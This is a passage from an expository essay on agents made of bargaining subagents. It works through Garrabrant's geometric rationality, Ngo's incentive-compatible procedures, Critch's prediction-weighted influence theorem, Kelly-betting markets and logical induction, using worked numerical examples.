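Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, whom he treats as one agent. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. Given only those options, they would choose Boston, because Bob's preference is stronger. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California, which would be much better for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. They decide to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob already does so well in the more likely case.

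With equal exponents and utilities chosen to fit the story, the couple's reasoning looks like this:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Boston | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 4.2 | 8.2 | 34.44 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 4 | 8.4 | 33.6 |

California itself is worth 4 to Alice and 10 to Bob. The last two plans differ only in what happens if there is no offer. Under independence, the couple should therefore rank them as they rank Atlanta and Boston, but they reverse the order.

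A bookmaker could apparently exploit this. Once the offer has fallen through, he can let the couple pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, a plan they could have had for nothing. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they still give weight to the possible world in which Bob got his job. They follow the policy they chose in advance, even though the part of it that favoured Bob can no longer happen. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that such an agent has to remember its plan and cannot judge each decision afresh. Garrabrant extends the idea to a couple who never discussed Atlanta and Boston and simply ask what they would have agreed. That is harder to defend, because two people can easily disagree about the terms of an agreement they never made.

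One critic argued that the couple does not violate independence if one describes the outcomes properly. Moving to Atlanta after missing a job offer could count as a different outcome from moving there when no offer was ever possible, and an ordinary utility function can give the two different values. But the couple's choice depends on how likely the offer was. With the numbers above, they pick Atlanta if the chance of the offer was more than one third and Boston if it was less. The description of each outcome would therefore have to include the probabilities of things that did not happen, and independence would then rule out very little.

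Another critic proposed that Bob compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which could leave both of them better off than the plan they chose. Garrabrant replied that he had picked a large decision because efficient compensation would be hard to arrange. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* makes the general point with an example in which Alice and Bob divide some tokens. If they can also exchange money, the efficient deal may be for Bob to take all the tokens and Alice to take a fair share of the money, so a Nash bargain over the tokens alone wastes value. The strength of Garrabrant's example therefore depends on whether an agent's parts have any way to compensate each other.

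*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* argues for the independence axiom using sequences of choices and is not concerned with coalitions. It identifies the axiom's conflict with preferences like those in Allais's example as the standard objection. Garrabrant's objection is different because his couple violates the axiom only to be fair to both members.

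### Weights that change with the problem

A Nash bargain is closer to a weighted sum than the dispute over independence suggests. The novelist's bargain also maximised a weighted sum, and a short derivation shows why this always happens. Write u₁* and u₂* for what the two subagents get in the bargain, with the disagreement payoffs d and bargaining powers a as before. Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising its logarithm,

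a₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + a₂ log(u₂ − d₂).

Now take any other feasible pair of payoffs, u₁ and u₂, and move a small distance from the bargain towards it. If the agent can randomise, every point on the way is feasible. The logarithm changes at the rate

a₁(u₁ − u₁*)/(u₁* − d₁) + a₂(u₂ − u₂*)/(u₂* − d₂).

This rate cannot be positive, because the bargain was already the best point. So no feasible pair has a higher weighted sum w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ than the bargain, where each weight wᵢ is aᵢ/(uᵢ* − dᵢ). Garrabrant uses the same step to show that one can rescale the utilities so that a utilitarian, who maximises the average, and an egalitarian, who maximises the smallest gain, both accept the Nash bargain.

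The weights depend on the bargain, however, and the bargain depends on the options. Here are two problems for subagents with equal bargaining powers and disagreement payoffs of zero:

| Best available payoffs | Nash bargain | Implied weights |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ + u₂ = 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 : 1 |
| u₁/2 + u₂ = 1 | 1 and 1/2 | 1 : 2 |

No single pair of weights reproduces both bargains. A maximiser with weights of 1:1 would give everything in the second problem to the first subagent, and one with weights of 1:2 would give everything in the first problem to the second subagent.

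If the subagents instead strike a single bargain over both problems in advance, they act as if maximising a sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Suppose each problem is equally likely to come up. Bargaining separately over each problem gives the first subagent an expected utility of 0.75 and the second 0.5. Bargaining once over the whole plan gives them 1 and 0.5, because the second subagent takes everything in the first problem and the first takes everything in the second. A maximiser that weighted their utilities 2:3 would make the same choices. Separate bargaining leaves both subagents worse off than they need to be, since a slight change to the joint plan would give them 0.9 and 0.55.

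*Respecting Your Local Preferences*, another essay on geometric rationality, contains a case with the same structure. Someone may be in any of five kinds of world, numbered 1 to 5, and divides their time between playing video games and pressing a button that might save the world. The button's chance of working is proportional to the world's number. The part that wants to save the world has 2/3 of the bargaining power, and the part that wants to play has 1/3. If they bargain over all five worlds together, the person plays in worlds 1 and 2 and presses the button in worlds 3, 4 and 5. Summed across the worlds, the world-saving part scores 12 and the playing part scores 2. If they bargained separately in each world, the person would press the button two thirds of the time in every world, and the scores would fall to 10 and about 1.7.

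The same arithmetic applies to the married couple. When they choose only between Atlanta and Boston, the implied weights are 1 for Alice and 2 for Bob. The chance of California changes these to about 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob. Once they agree on a plan for every contingency, a maximiser with the new weights could carry it out. A Nash coalition therefore departs from fixed weights mainly when it faces problems its members did not bargain over in advance. When options tie, as with the indivisible cake, it also strictly prefers a coin toss to choosing an option outright, while a maximiser is indifferent.

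### Ngo and his critics

Readers of Ngo's cake example made much the same point. One objected that he had not taken Alice's preferences seriously. If she values cake in proportion to its amount, she should accept getting nothing in half of all cases in exchange for slightly more than twice as many cakes in the other half. She and Bob would then build a maximiser that gives every cake to whichever of them is easier to supply, because both can expect more cake that way. If extra cake matters less to someone who already has some, a weighted sum will divide it. For example, if Alice and Bob each value an amount x at √x, equal weights give each half.

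Another reader argued that two merging agents should at least reach a Pareto-optimal result, since otherwise both could do better, and that the mergers that achieve this produce a utility maximiser. If the frontier of possible payoffs is curved, the merged agent can reach the agreed point by maximising one utility function, without randomness. The parties may have to toss a coin to decide which maximiser to become if the frontier is straight.

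Ngo accepted the first reader's points about ideal bargaining but said that the approach fails once bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. If the cake goes to whoever is cheaper to supply, both parties have a reason to misreport their costs. A party that learns it will get no more cake has a reason to leave the deal. Outsiders can also interfere. An ally of Alice might divert Bob's resources to her by offering the merged agent cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them. Ngo sees these difficulties as signs that expected utility theory omits something fundamental, whereas his critics regard them as practical complications.

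The mathematics supports the critics as long as the parties know each other's utilities, can foresee their options and will keep their word. Ngo argues that real parties rarely meet these conditions. A third reader doubted that even this calls for a new kind of agent, since an individual could choose to listen to several others and act as their coalition would want. The individual would then behave as a coalition does, but the others would keep their influence only as long as the individual kept listening.

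### Bargaining over procedures

Ngo proposes that subagents should bargain over how to make decisions instead of over outcomes. To agree on outcomes in advance, they would have to specify what to do in every possible situation, and they cannot foresee them all. A weighted sum of utilities does extend to new situations, but building it requires knowing the subagents' utilities, and usually the only way to learn them is to ask the subagents, who could lie. Ngo therefore wants incentive-compatible procedures, under which each subagent does best by reporting honestly and following the rules.

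In his example, Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece. If Alice knows nothing about Bob's tastes, only an equal cut guarantees her half of the cake's value. But suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and she knows that Bob cares only about chocolate. She can put just over half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob will take the first piece, leaving her almost three quarters of the cake. The procedure is therefore incentive-compatible only while the parties know little about each other, and the subagents of a single agent may know each other very well.

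Ngo lists other simple procedures: giving each subagent sole charge of one type of decision, picking a subagent at random for each decision, voting between two options, or letting one subagent choose which other to put in charge. In principle, the subagents could use Nash's rule to choose among procedures, though Ngo knows of little work on this. He admits that incentive-compatible procedures are hard to design and that an agent that uses one may have no beliefs or goals in the usual sense.

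To recover something like beliefs and goals, Ngo turns to active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, a goal is a prediction that the agent holds so firmly that it acts to make it true. A subagent is then a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within the agent. The standard way to combine conflicting predictions is to average them and give more weight to the more confident ones, but a subagent can profit by adjusting its report to what it expects the others to report. Ngo would replace the average with a different mechanism for each of three tasks:

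- For beliefs, he proposes a prediction market, where subagents buy shares in claims they think underpriced and sell shares in claims they think overpriced.
- For actions, he proposes an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan. Someone who expects a complex plan to succeed can profit by predicting any part of it, but someone who wants it to succeed needs control over all of it.
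- For values, he proposes a vote, because no later observation reveals which values were correct and so nothing could settle the bets in a market.

The market's prices would serve as the agent's beliefs and the outcome of the vote as its goals. Ngo conjectures that expected utility maximisers who bargained over procedures would often settle on something like this combination. He cites Critch's result that an optimal agreement shifts influence towards the parties whose predictions come true, which supports the market but offers no comparable support for the auction or the vote.

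### Random ballots

Ngo takes the voting method from *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), in which Newberry and Ord imagine that a person unsure about ethics has an internal parliament. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This is a random ballot, since it has the same effect as drawing one ballot at random and choosing the option marked on it.

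Under majority voting, a theory with 51 per cent of the delegates could win every time, whereas under a random ballot the other 49 per cent keep a substantial chance of winning. In an example from Newberry and Ord, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The theory that only human welfare matters has 40 per cent of her confidence and favours the pie, and three other theories forbid it. Without negotiation, she would have a 40 per cent chance of eating the pie. But the delegates who favour the pie care only mildly about dinner, so they might vote for the linguine in exchange for support on a later question.

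The method is incentive-compatible as long as nobody makes deals. A ballot has an effect only if it is drawn, so each voter does best to name its favourite option. Negotiation improves the results but weakens this property. If the novelist's writer and idler have equal votes, drawing a ballot without a deal gives each an even chance of a day worth 10, or 5 on average. Splitting the day is worth 6 to each, so both gain if they agree to vote for the split. But each can hold out for more by pretending to care only about its favourite option. Ngo acknowledges that bargaining rewards extreme opening positions of this kind.

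Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider two moral theories that disagree about two options. They take the disagreement point to be the worst available result for each theory, and use the person's confidence in each theory as its bargaining power. The Nash bargain is then the same lottery that a random ballot would produce. For the indivisible cake, if Alice has a bargaining power of 0.7 and Bob 0.3, Alice gets the cake with probability 0.7.

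With more options, the two methods can give different results, and the ballot also changes what happens if negotiations fail. If the novelist's writer has 70 per cent of the votes, a ballot without a deal gives the writer 7 and the idler 3. A Nash bargain that starts from those values gives them 7.7 and 3.45. When a failed negotiation meant a wasted day, the same bargaining powers gave them 7 and 4.5. Using the ballot as the fallback therefore helps the stronger subagent, so the idler would have a reason to oppose it when the two were choosing a procedure.

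### When pooling benefits every member

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Lee, Kondor and Ngo ask when joining a composite agent benefits all of its members. They model each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what it expects and what it aims for. A subagent acts by drawing an outcome at random from its distribution. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. This choice is motivated by the training of language models, which maximises the log probability of text. A subagent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher when the outcome is drawn from the composite's distribution than when it is drawn from its own.

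They compare two ways to combine the distributions. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the subagents' probabilities. Logarithmic pooling raises each subagent's probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the novelist's writer and idler both strongly favour splitting the day and disagree about the alternatives. With equal weights, the two methods give the following results:

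| Distribution | Split | Write | Rest | Writer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's own | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.358 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.445 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.318 |

The idler's distribution reverses the last two probabilities, so its expected utilities are the same as the writer's. Logarithmic pooling benefits both because it moves probability from the options they disagree about to the one they agree on.

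Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling cannot benefit one member without harming another. They compare it to picking a dictator at random. A random ballot also amounts to linear pooling when each subagent draws its vote from its own distribution. By this measure, Ngo's proposed voting method therefore cannot benefit everyone unless the subagents negotiate before they vote.

Logarithmic pooling fails in the same way when there are only two outcomes, because the pooled probability of an outcome then lies between the probabilities that the two subagents give it. If both think the outcome likely, the more confident one loses, and if they favour different outcomes, both lose. With three or more outcomes, for any positive weights chosen in advance, there are some groups in which every member gains, but there are also groups whose members cannot all gain under any weights.

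These results have less bearing on utility maximisers than they might appear to. The writer gains from the pool only because it would choose at random on its own. It would do better by splitting the day for certain, which would give it a utility of −0.105, and a maximiser with the same utilities would do that. The composite's utility function is a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The composite differs from a single maximiser because, like the writer, it draws its outcome at random.

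Lee and colleagues also find that if a composite can be divided so that every member gains, so can any composite close enough to it, which means these arrangements do not depend on exact probabilities. But the members cannot all gain if each is only a slight variation on the composite. A member can also gain while one of its own parts loses. For example, the novelist could benefit from joining a writers' group while her idler became worse off. This is awkward for Ngo, who wants a theory of agency that applies equally to the parts of a mind, to whole people and to countries.

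## The view that influence should follow accurate prediction

Harsanyi's fixed weights are enough only when the parts of an agent share beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved that when their beliefs differ, the weights must change as the agent learns. Critch and Russell present the same result. Each part's weight is multiplied by the probability that part assigned to what the agent then observed, so parts that predict well gain influence over the agent's actions.

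### A bet on the colour of a cake

Both papers use the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Half a cake is worth 20 to each, a whole cake 30, and no cake 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

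No fixed weights produce it. Suppose the robot gives Alice's utility a weight of r and Bob's a weight of 1 − r. Once it has seen the cake, it compares 30r for giving Alice everything, 20 for splitting, and 30(1 − r) for giving Bob everything. Whatever the colour, it gives Alice everything if r is above two thirds, gives Bob everything if r is below one third, and splits the cake in between. When r is exactly two thirds, giving Alice everything ties with splitting, and the robot could let the colour break the tie. But Bob would never get more than half, so he could expect 20 at most. The same goes for Alice when r is one third.

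Harsanyi's theorem fails here because Alice and Bob have no shared probabilities for calculating the expected value of a combined utility function.

### The theorem and why it holds

Let h be the history of what the agent has observed and done so far. P₁(h) is the probability that part 1 gave to those observations at the start, given the actions that the agent took. (Taking the actions as given means that a part earns nothing by predicting the agent's own choices.) E₁[u₁ | h, a] is the utility that part 1 expects, by its own beliefs, if the agent now takes action a and then continues with its policy. The theorem states that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that, after every history, the policy picks an action that maximises

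w₁ × P₁(h) × E₁[u₁ | h, a] + w₂ × P₂(h) × E₂[u₂ | h, a].

If one starting weight is zero, the policy must also break ties in that part's favour. When the parts share the same beliefs, P₁(h) and P₂(h) are equal and cancel, leaving Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

The proof starts as Harsanyi's does. Because the agent can randomise between policies, the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a convex set, so every Pareto-optimal pair maximises some weighted sum w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂]. The expectations E₁ and E₂ use the first and second part's own probabilities, respectively.

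The weighted sum above equals a single agent's expected utility in an imaginary world where someone tosses a hidden coin before the agent starts. With probability w₁, the world works as part 1 believes and only part 1's utility counts, and with probability w₂ the same is true of part 2. A policy that is optimal for this single agent is therefore Pareto optimal for the two parts.

The single agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin fell. Once the agent has seen h, the probability that the coin favoured part 1 is proportional to w₁ × P₁(h), by Bayes' rule. These updated probabilities are the shifting weights in the theorem.

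The agent as a whole therefore differs from a maximiser with fixed weights. It still maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function, but that function depends on a coin that does not exist. Critch calls the coin a fiction that links how the world is to what ought to happen in it. He speculates that if a person's mind worked roughly this way, learning about the world might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

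### Two subagents and the weather

Suppose the novelist's writer and idler start with weights of 0.5 each. Every day, the writer gives rain a probability of 0.8 and the idler gives it 0.2, whatever the weather has been so far. As before, each values a whole day of its own activity at 10 and a split day at 6.

After one rainy day, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 when rescaled to add up to 1. After a second, they become 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.94 and 0.06. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of the writer's weight to the idler's by four, and each dry day divides it by four. The novelist splits the day when both weights lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

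| Weather observed so far | Writer's weight | Idler's weight | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | Split the day |
| Rain | 0.80 | 0.20 | Write all day |
| Rain, rain | 0.94 | 0.06 | Write all day |
| Rain, rain, dry | 0.80 | 0.20 | Write all day |
| Rain, rain, dry, dry | 0.50 | 0.50 | Split the day |

If she looks out of the window on the first morning before choosing, she will write if it is raining and rest if it is dry. The writer and the idler each expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 from this policy, whereas splitting the day would give each 6.

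Each subagent also expects to end up with nearly all the influence. If it rains on 80 per cent of days, the writer will be right and the idler's weight will shrink towards zero. If it rains on half of them, neither predicts better, and the weights will keep swinging back and forth.

### The same numbers from a betting market

An internal betting market produces the same weights if the subagents are Kelly bettors, meaning each bets to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. J. Kelly published this rule in 1956. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) showed that the price of a bet in a market of such bettors is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

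Suppose a share that pays $1 if it rains costs m dollars, and a share that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 1 − m. A Kelly bettor who gives rain a probability of p spends a fraction p of its wealth on rain shares and the rest on dry shares. If it rains, its wealth is multiplied by p/m. The bettors bet only against each other, so their total wealth stays the same, which requires m to be the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities. Multiplying each bettor's wealth by p and dividing by that average is the same calculation as Bayes' rule.

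If the writer and the idler start with $50 each, rain shares cost 50 cents. The writer spends $40 on 80 rain shares and $10 on 20 dry shares, and the idler does the reverse. (The writer is risking only $30, because 20 shares of each kind pay $20 whatever happens.) If it rains, the writer has $80 and the idler $20. The next day, a rain share costs 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 dollars, and after a second rainy day the writer has about $94 and the idler about $6.

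Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and randomly chosen beliefs about the probability of an event. The event had a 50% chance of happening in each period. The bettors never changed their beliefs, but the price closely tracked how often the event had happened so far, because money moved to the more accurate bettors. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 periods. The wealthiest bettors were then those who believed its probability was about two thirds, and wealth was spread across the beliefs as a Bayesian who began by treating them as equally likely would have spread probability.

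After any number of days, the market's probability for the whole run of outcomes is guaranteed to be at least a bettor's starting share of the wealth times the bettor's own probability for that run. This is because the bettor's current share equals its starting share times its probability for the run, divided by the market's probability, and no share can exceed 1. The writer started with a share of 0.5 and gave two rainy days a probability of 0.64, so the market's probability had to be at least 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32. It was 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34.

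The match with Bayes' rule depends on how the subagents bet. Many gamblers stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. If the writer and the idler both staked half the Kelly amount, two rainy days would leave them with about $77 and $23, so influence would shift too slowly to be Pareto optimal. In another simulation, where bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile and overreacted to recent outcomes. A good forecaster that bets badly can even lose its wealth to a Kelly bettor with a worse record. A subagent in Critch's policy cannot make this mistake, because the policy adjusts its weight directly.

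Forecasters have begun to use the equivalence in the other direction. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) treats competing forecasting models, such as election models, as Kelly bettors and measures each model's credibility by its bankroll. The bankrolls change whenever the models revise their forecasts, so the models can be evaluated before the final result is known.

### Why a subagent would bet its influence

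The usual argument for Kelly betting is that it almost surely leads to more wealth than any other strategy as the number of bets grows (LessWrong, *Kelly Criterion*). Abram Demski, who writes on agent foundations, argues in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* that the best reasons for using the rule depend on valuing money logarithmically. In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, he applies Critch's theorem to a coalition that chooses its own policy. He is puzzled that the members shift their weights as though they were Kelly bettors, since nothing suggests that they value weight logarithmically.

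In the novelist's case, raising the writer's weight from 0.50 to 0.55 changes nothing, because she still splits the day. If it rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the idler loses all its rest. A selfish idler should therefore ignore small bets that would leave the day split and care a great deal about those that could end the split, but the theorem's formula doesn't include these thresholds. Demski concluded that the members bet for the common good, because exchanging weight in this way keeps the coalition's policy Pareto optimal.

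A reader of his essay replied that selfish motives are enough, because influence does not work like money. A subagent that loses a bet gets no direct benefit from its remaining influence, which only reflects how badly it agreed to be treated in a case it thought unlikely. Suppose half a cake becomes more valuable to Alice and Bob while a whole cake is still worth 30. Both prefer splitting to betting on the colour once half is worth more than 27. The shifted weights give the same threshold. If the cake is red, Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1, so giving her everything scores 27, and the robot splits the cake if half is worth more.

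Garrabrant has another reason to bet this way, which applies even to a single bet. Suppose he has $100, thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, and can bet on either side at even odds. To maximise his expected money, he should bet all of it on heads, which leaves him with nothing if the coin lands tails. He suggests instead treating the heads hypothesis as the owner of $60 and the tails hypothesis as the owner of $40. He then bets each hypothesis's money on that hypothesis, and the two bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet. It is also a Nash bargain between his future selves in the two outcomes, with having no money as the disagreement point and the probabilities as bargaining powers.

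Under this rule, it makes no difference whether we count the bettors as separate agents or as a single agent. Suppose a friend of Garrabrant's also has $100 and thinks tails has a 90 per cent chance, so she bets $80 on tails. He bets $20 on heads, so their net bet is $60 on tails. A third person with $200 who trusts them equally gives tails a 65 per cent chance and also bets $60 on it. If the coin lands heads, Garrabrant has $120 and his friend $20, and the third person should now trust him six times as much as his friend. If everyone instead bet all their money on the side they thought likelier, the two friends' bets would cancel, while the third person would bet $200 on tails.

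Garrabrant's argument depends on the idea that a hypothesis can own something. Someone who only wants the most money on average will not accept this idea. It is more natural for subagents with different goals, since they do have separate interests to protect.

### Traders that know only one pattern

So far each subagent has been able to assign a probability to everything the agent might observe. No agent with limited computing power can do this, because it may not know what its own beliefs imply. For example, someone may know how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π and still not know whether it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and the rules of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

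Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, solved part of the problem with an internal market. Each mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price on a given day is the probability the reasoner gives to the statement. A slow process of deduction proves theorems one after another. A trader is a computer program that chooses what to buy and sell each day based on the prices.

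A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, counting every outcome consistent with the theorems proved so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked about $5 and from then on gains 50 cents a day without limit. The logical induction criterion states that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor. "Efficiently computable" means that the trader's running time on day n is at most polynomial in n, although *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this particular limit is not crucial.

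The algorithm that meets the criterion works as follows:

1. It lists all the efficient traders and lets one more of them start trading each day.
2. It runs a copy of each trader with every possible whole-dollar budget. It scales down any order that could lose more than the copy has left, and stops a copy that could already have lost its whole budget.
3. It adds up the orders of all the copies and gives trader number k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, all the copies together can never lose more than $2. If any one trader could exploit the market, its unlimited gains would outweigh the others' losses, and the combined trader would exploit the market as well.
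4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true. Its gains over all days then stay below $1, so it cannot exploit the market, and neither can any trader on the list.

The fourth step needs traders whose orders change smoothly with the price. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above, the market could not settle at any price. If the trader instead moved gradually from buying to selling, the market could settle at a price in between, where the trader does neither.

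A trader's influence depends on its place in the list, its budget and the money it has made. Unlike the writer and the idler, it doesn't have to predict how the world will turn out. If a statement and its negation together cost less than $1, a trader can profit by buying both, without interpreting the statement. Garrabrant and colleagues count this among the market's main advantages over methods that combine complete forecasts. It also makes the market more like Minsky's picture of a mind, because a trader that follows one simple rule can be as mindless as Builder and still contribute to the whole agent's beliefs.

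### What the market guarantees, and when

If a logical inductor ran for ever, its prices would converge to values that obey the laws of probability. Every theorem's price would approach $1, and every contradiction's would approach $0. Each proof describes a trader that would get rich if the prices didn't behave this way. For instance, if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60.

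Consistency in the limit does little to constrain beliefs on any particular day. A reasoner whose beliefs are consistent in the limit could still be certain both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1, right up to the day it finishes running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove that a logical inductor learns patterns before deduction confirms them. If a program can quickly generate a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if that theorem is proved much later. Similarly, if the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

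These results do not specify how large n must be. No computable rule can give the time a logical inductor will take to become confident of each theorem. Such a rule would make it possible to decide whether any given statement is provable, which no algorithm can do. One would search for a proof and, in parallel, for a day on which the statement's price was lower than the rule allows for a theorem. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement never approaches $1. The criterion also does not constrain prices over any finite period, so it would still hold if the first million days' prices were replaced with nonsense.

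"Logical Induction" says that its algorithm is not for practical use and calls the running time "abysmal". The algorithm also cannot direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a decision. The betting market's guarantee is therefore more useful to an agent that must act soon, because it holds from the first day, but it requires subagents that can give probabilities to everything they bet on.

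### Losing a say because of a bad forecast

A trader in a logical inductor has no goals for the world, and its wealth affects only what the agent believes. But in Critch's policy, a goal gains or loses influence along with the beliefs attached to it. After ten rainy days in a row, the idler's weight is about one in a million, although it values rest as much as before and predicting the weather has no bearing on whether rest is good. A subagent that assigns an event zero probability permanently loses all its influence if the event happens, because no later success can raise a weight of zero.

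The standard reply is that the subagent accepted a bet that was good according to its own beliefs. The idler put the chance of ten rainy days in a row at about one in ten million, and it gave up influence in that case in exchange for more influence in cases it thought far more likely. Critch stresses that the shift in priorities is not an assumption, because subagents that refused it would be turning down a policy that each of them prefers.

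This reply holds only if the starting weights let both parts gain, which Pareto optimality alone does not guarantee. Suppose the idler gives rain a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.2. With equal starting weights, the novelist still writes if it rains and rests if it is dry. The writer still expects 8, but the idler now expects only 5.5, less than the 6 it would get from splitting the day, so it would veto the policy. Both would accept a policy of resting if it is dry and, if it rains, writing with probability 0.6 and otherwise splitting the day. The writer then expects 6.72 and the idler 6.58, which corresponds to starting weights of about 0.46 for the writer and 0.54 for the idler. The parts therefore have to bargain over the starting weights, and Critch leaves that bargain to future work.

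Even when both subagents accept, it may be only because at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the true chance of rain is one half. If the novelist writes when it rains and rests when it is dry, the writer and the idler each get 5 on average, although each expected 8 and could have had 6 by splitting the day. Alice and Bob also lose if red and green cakes are equally common, since they get 15 each instead of 20. Betting influence can therefore replace a good compromise with a worse outcome for everyone, whereas betting money only moves it from one bettor to another.

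The theorem also assumes that each part knows what the others believe and has already taken it into account. If Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence that she has not, his opinion should change hers. Parts of a single agent usually see the same evidence, so they can go on disagreeing only if they started from different assumptions or reason differently. As they learn from each other, their beliefs converge and their weights move less. This learning would often benefit them. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online forecasting contest in which the simple average of all the predictions beat 99.7 per cent of the participants.

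A subagent may also gain by lying about its beliefs, a problem that Critch lists as unsolved. Suppose the idler still believes that rain has a probability of 0.2 but claims to believe 0.6. With equal starting weights, a rainy morning gives the writer a weight of only 0.57, so the novelist splits the day instead of writing. On a dry morning the idler's weight is 0.67, and the novelist still rests. By its real beliefs, the idler now expects 9.2 instead of 8, and the writer expects 4.8. If the weather stays dry, the lie makes the idler's forecasts look worse, so the idler would gain less from it over a long series of days. A designer who knows the rule could exploit it more directly by building a subagent with false beliefs.

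An alternative is to let prediction settle only what the agent believes. The subagents could pool their forecasts in a market and keep the weights on their goals fixed, much as Ngo proposes a market for beliefs and a vote for values. The novelist would then split every day, and neither subagent would lose influence through a bad forecast, so the idler would keep its say however wet the year turned out. But as long as the two disagree about the weather, each would prefer the bet to this arrangement, and they could still make it if they can make binding agreements.

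## The view that parts should buy control in an internal market

In an internal market for control, subagents bid money for the right to decide what the agent does next, and they earn money when their actions succeed. This rewards skill at choosing actions. Bets on events such as the weather instead give influence to subagents that predict well, even if they don't know how to act on their predictions.

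Unlike the writer and the idler, who wanted different things from the same day, the subagents in these markets want only money. Apart from start-up funds, that money comes from one reward that the environment pays to the agent as a whole. The idealised design is therefore a single maximiser of that reward, and the market departs from it when a subagent can get rich or keep control without raising the reward. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, call an outside standard of this kind a "world utility". They point out that letting the parts trade with money raises some world utilities and lowers others, since anything that raises a measure lowers its negative. A market is therefore not guaranteed to serve an agent well, and whether it does depends on the rules for bidding and payment.

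### A chain of payments

Suppose the novelist wants to sell a short story to a magazine that pays 10. One of her subagents can outline a story, another can draft it, and a third can revise the draft. Before each stage, the subagents hold an auction. The highest bidder pays its bid to the subagent that acted before it, does its work, and owns the story until the next auction. The first buyer has no predecessor, so it pays the house, an account that belongs to none of the subagents.

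The outliner bids 2, the drafter bids 5 and the reviser bids 8:

| Subagent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliner | 2 to the house | 5 from the drafter | 3 |
| Drafter | 5 to the outliner | 8 from the reviser | 3 |
| Reviser | 8 to the drafter | 10 from the magazine | 2 |

The profits add up to 8, and the house has the other 2. Only the reviser dealt with the magazine, but the outliner and the drafter also earned money because someone paid for their work. The drafter only has to know what the reviser will pay for, not what magazines like.

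The chain also punishes useless work. If a subagent buys the outline for 6 and adds nothing to it, the drafter will still pay only 5, so the subagent loses 1. But overbidding gives the seller too much credit. If the reviser pays 12 for the draft, it loses 2 and the drafter's profit rises from 3 to 7. The drafter can keep making this extra profit until the reviser runs out of money, whether or not its drafts make the story better.

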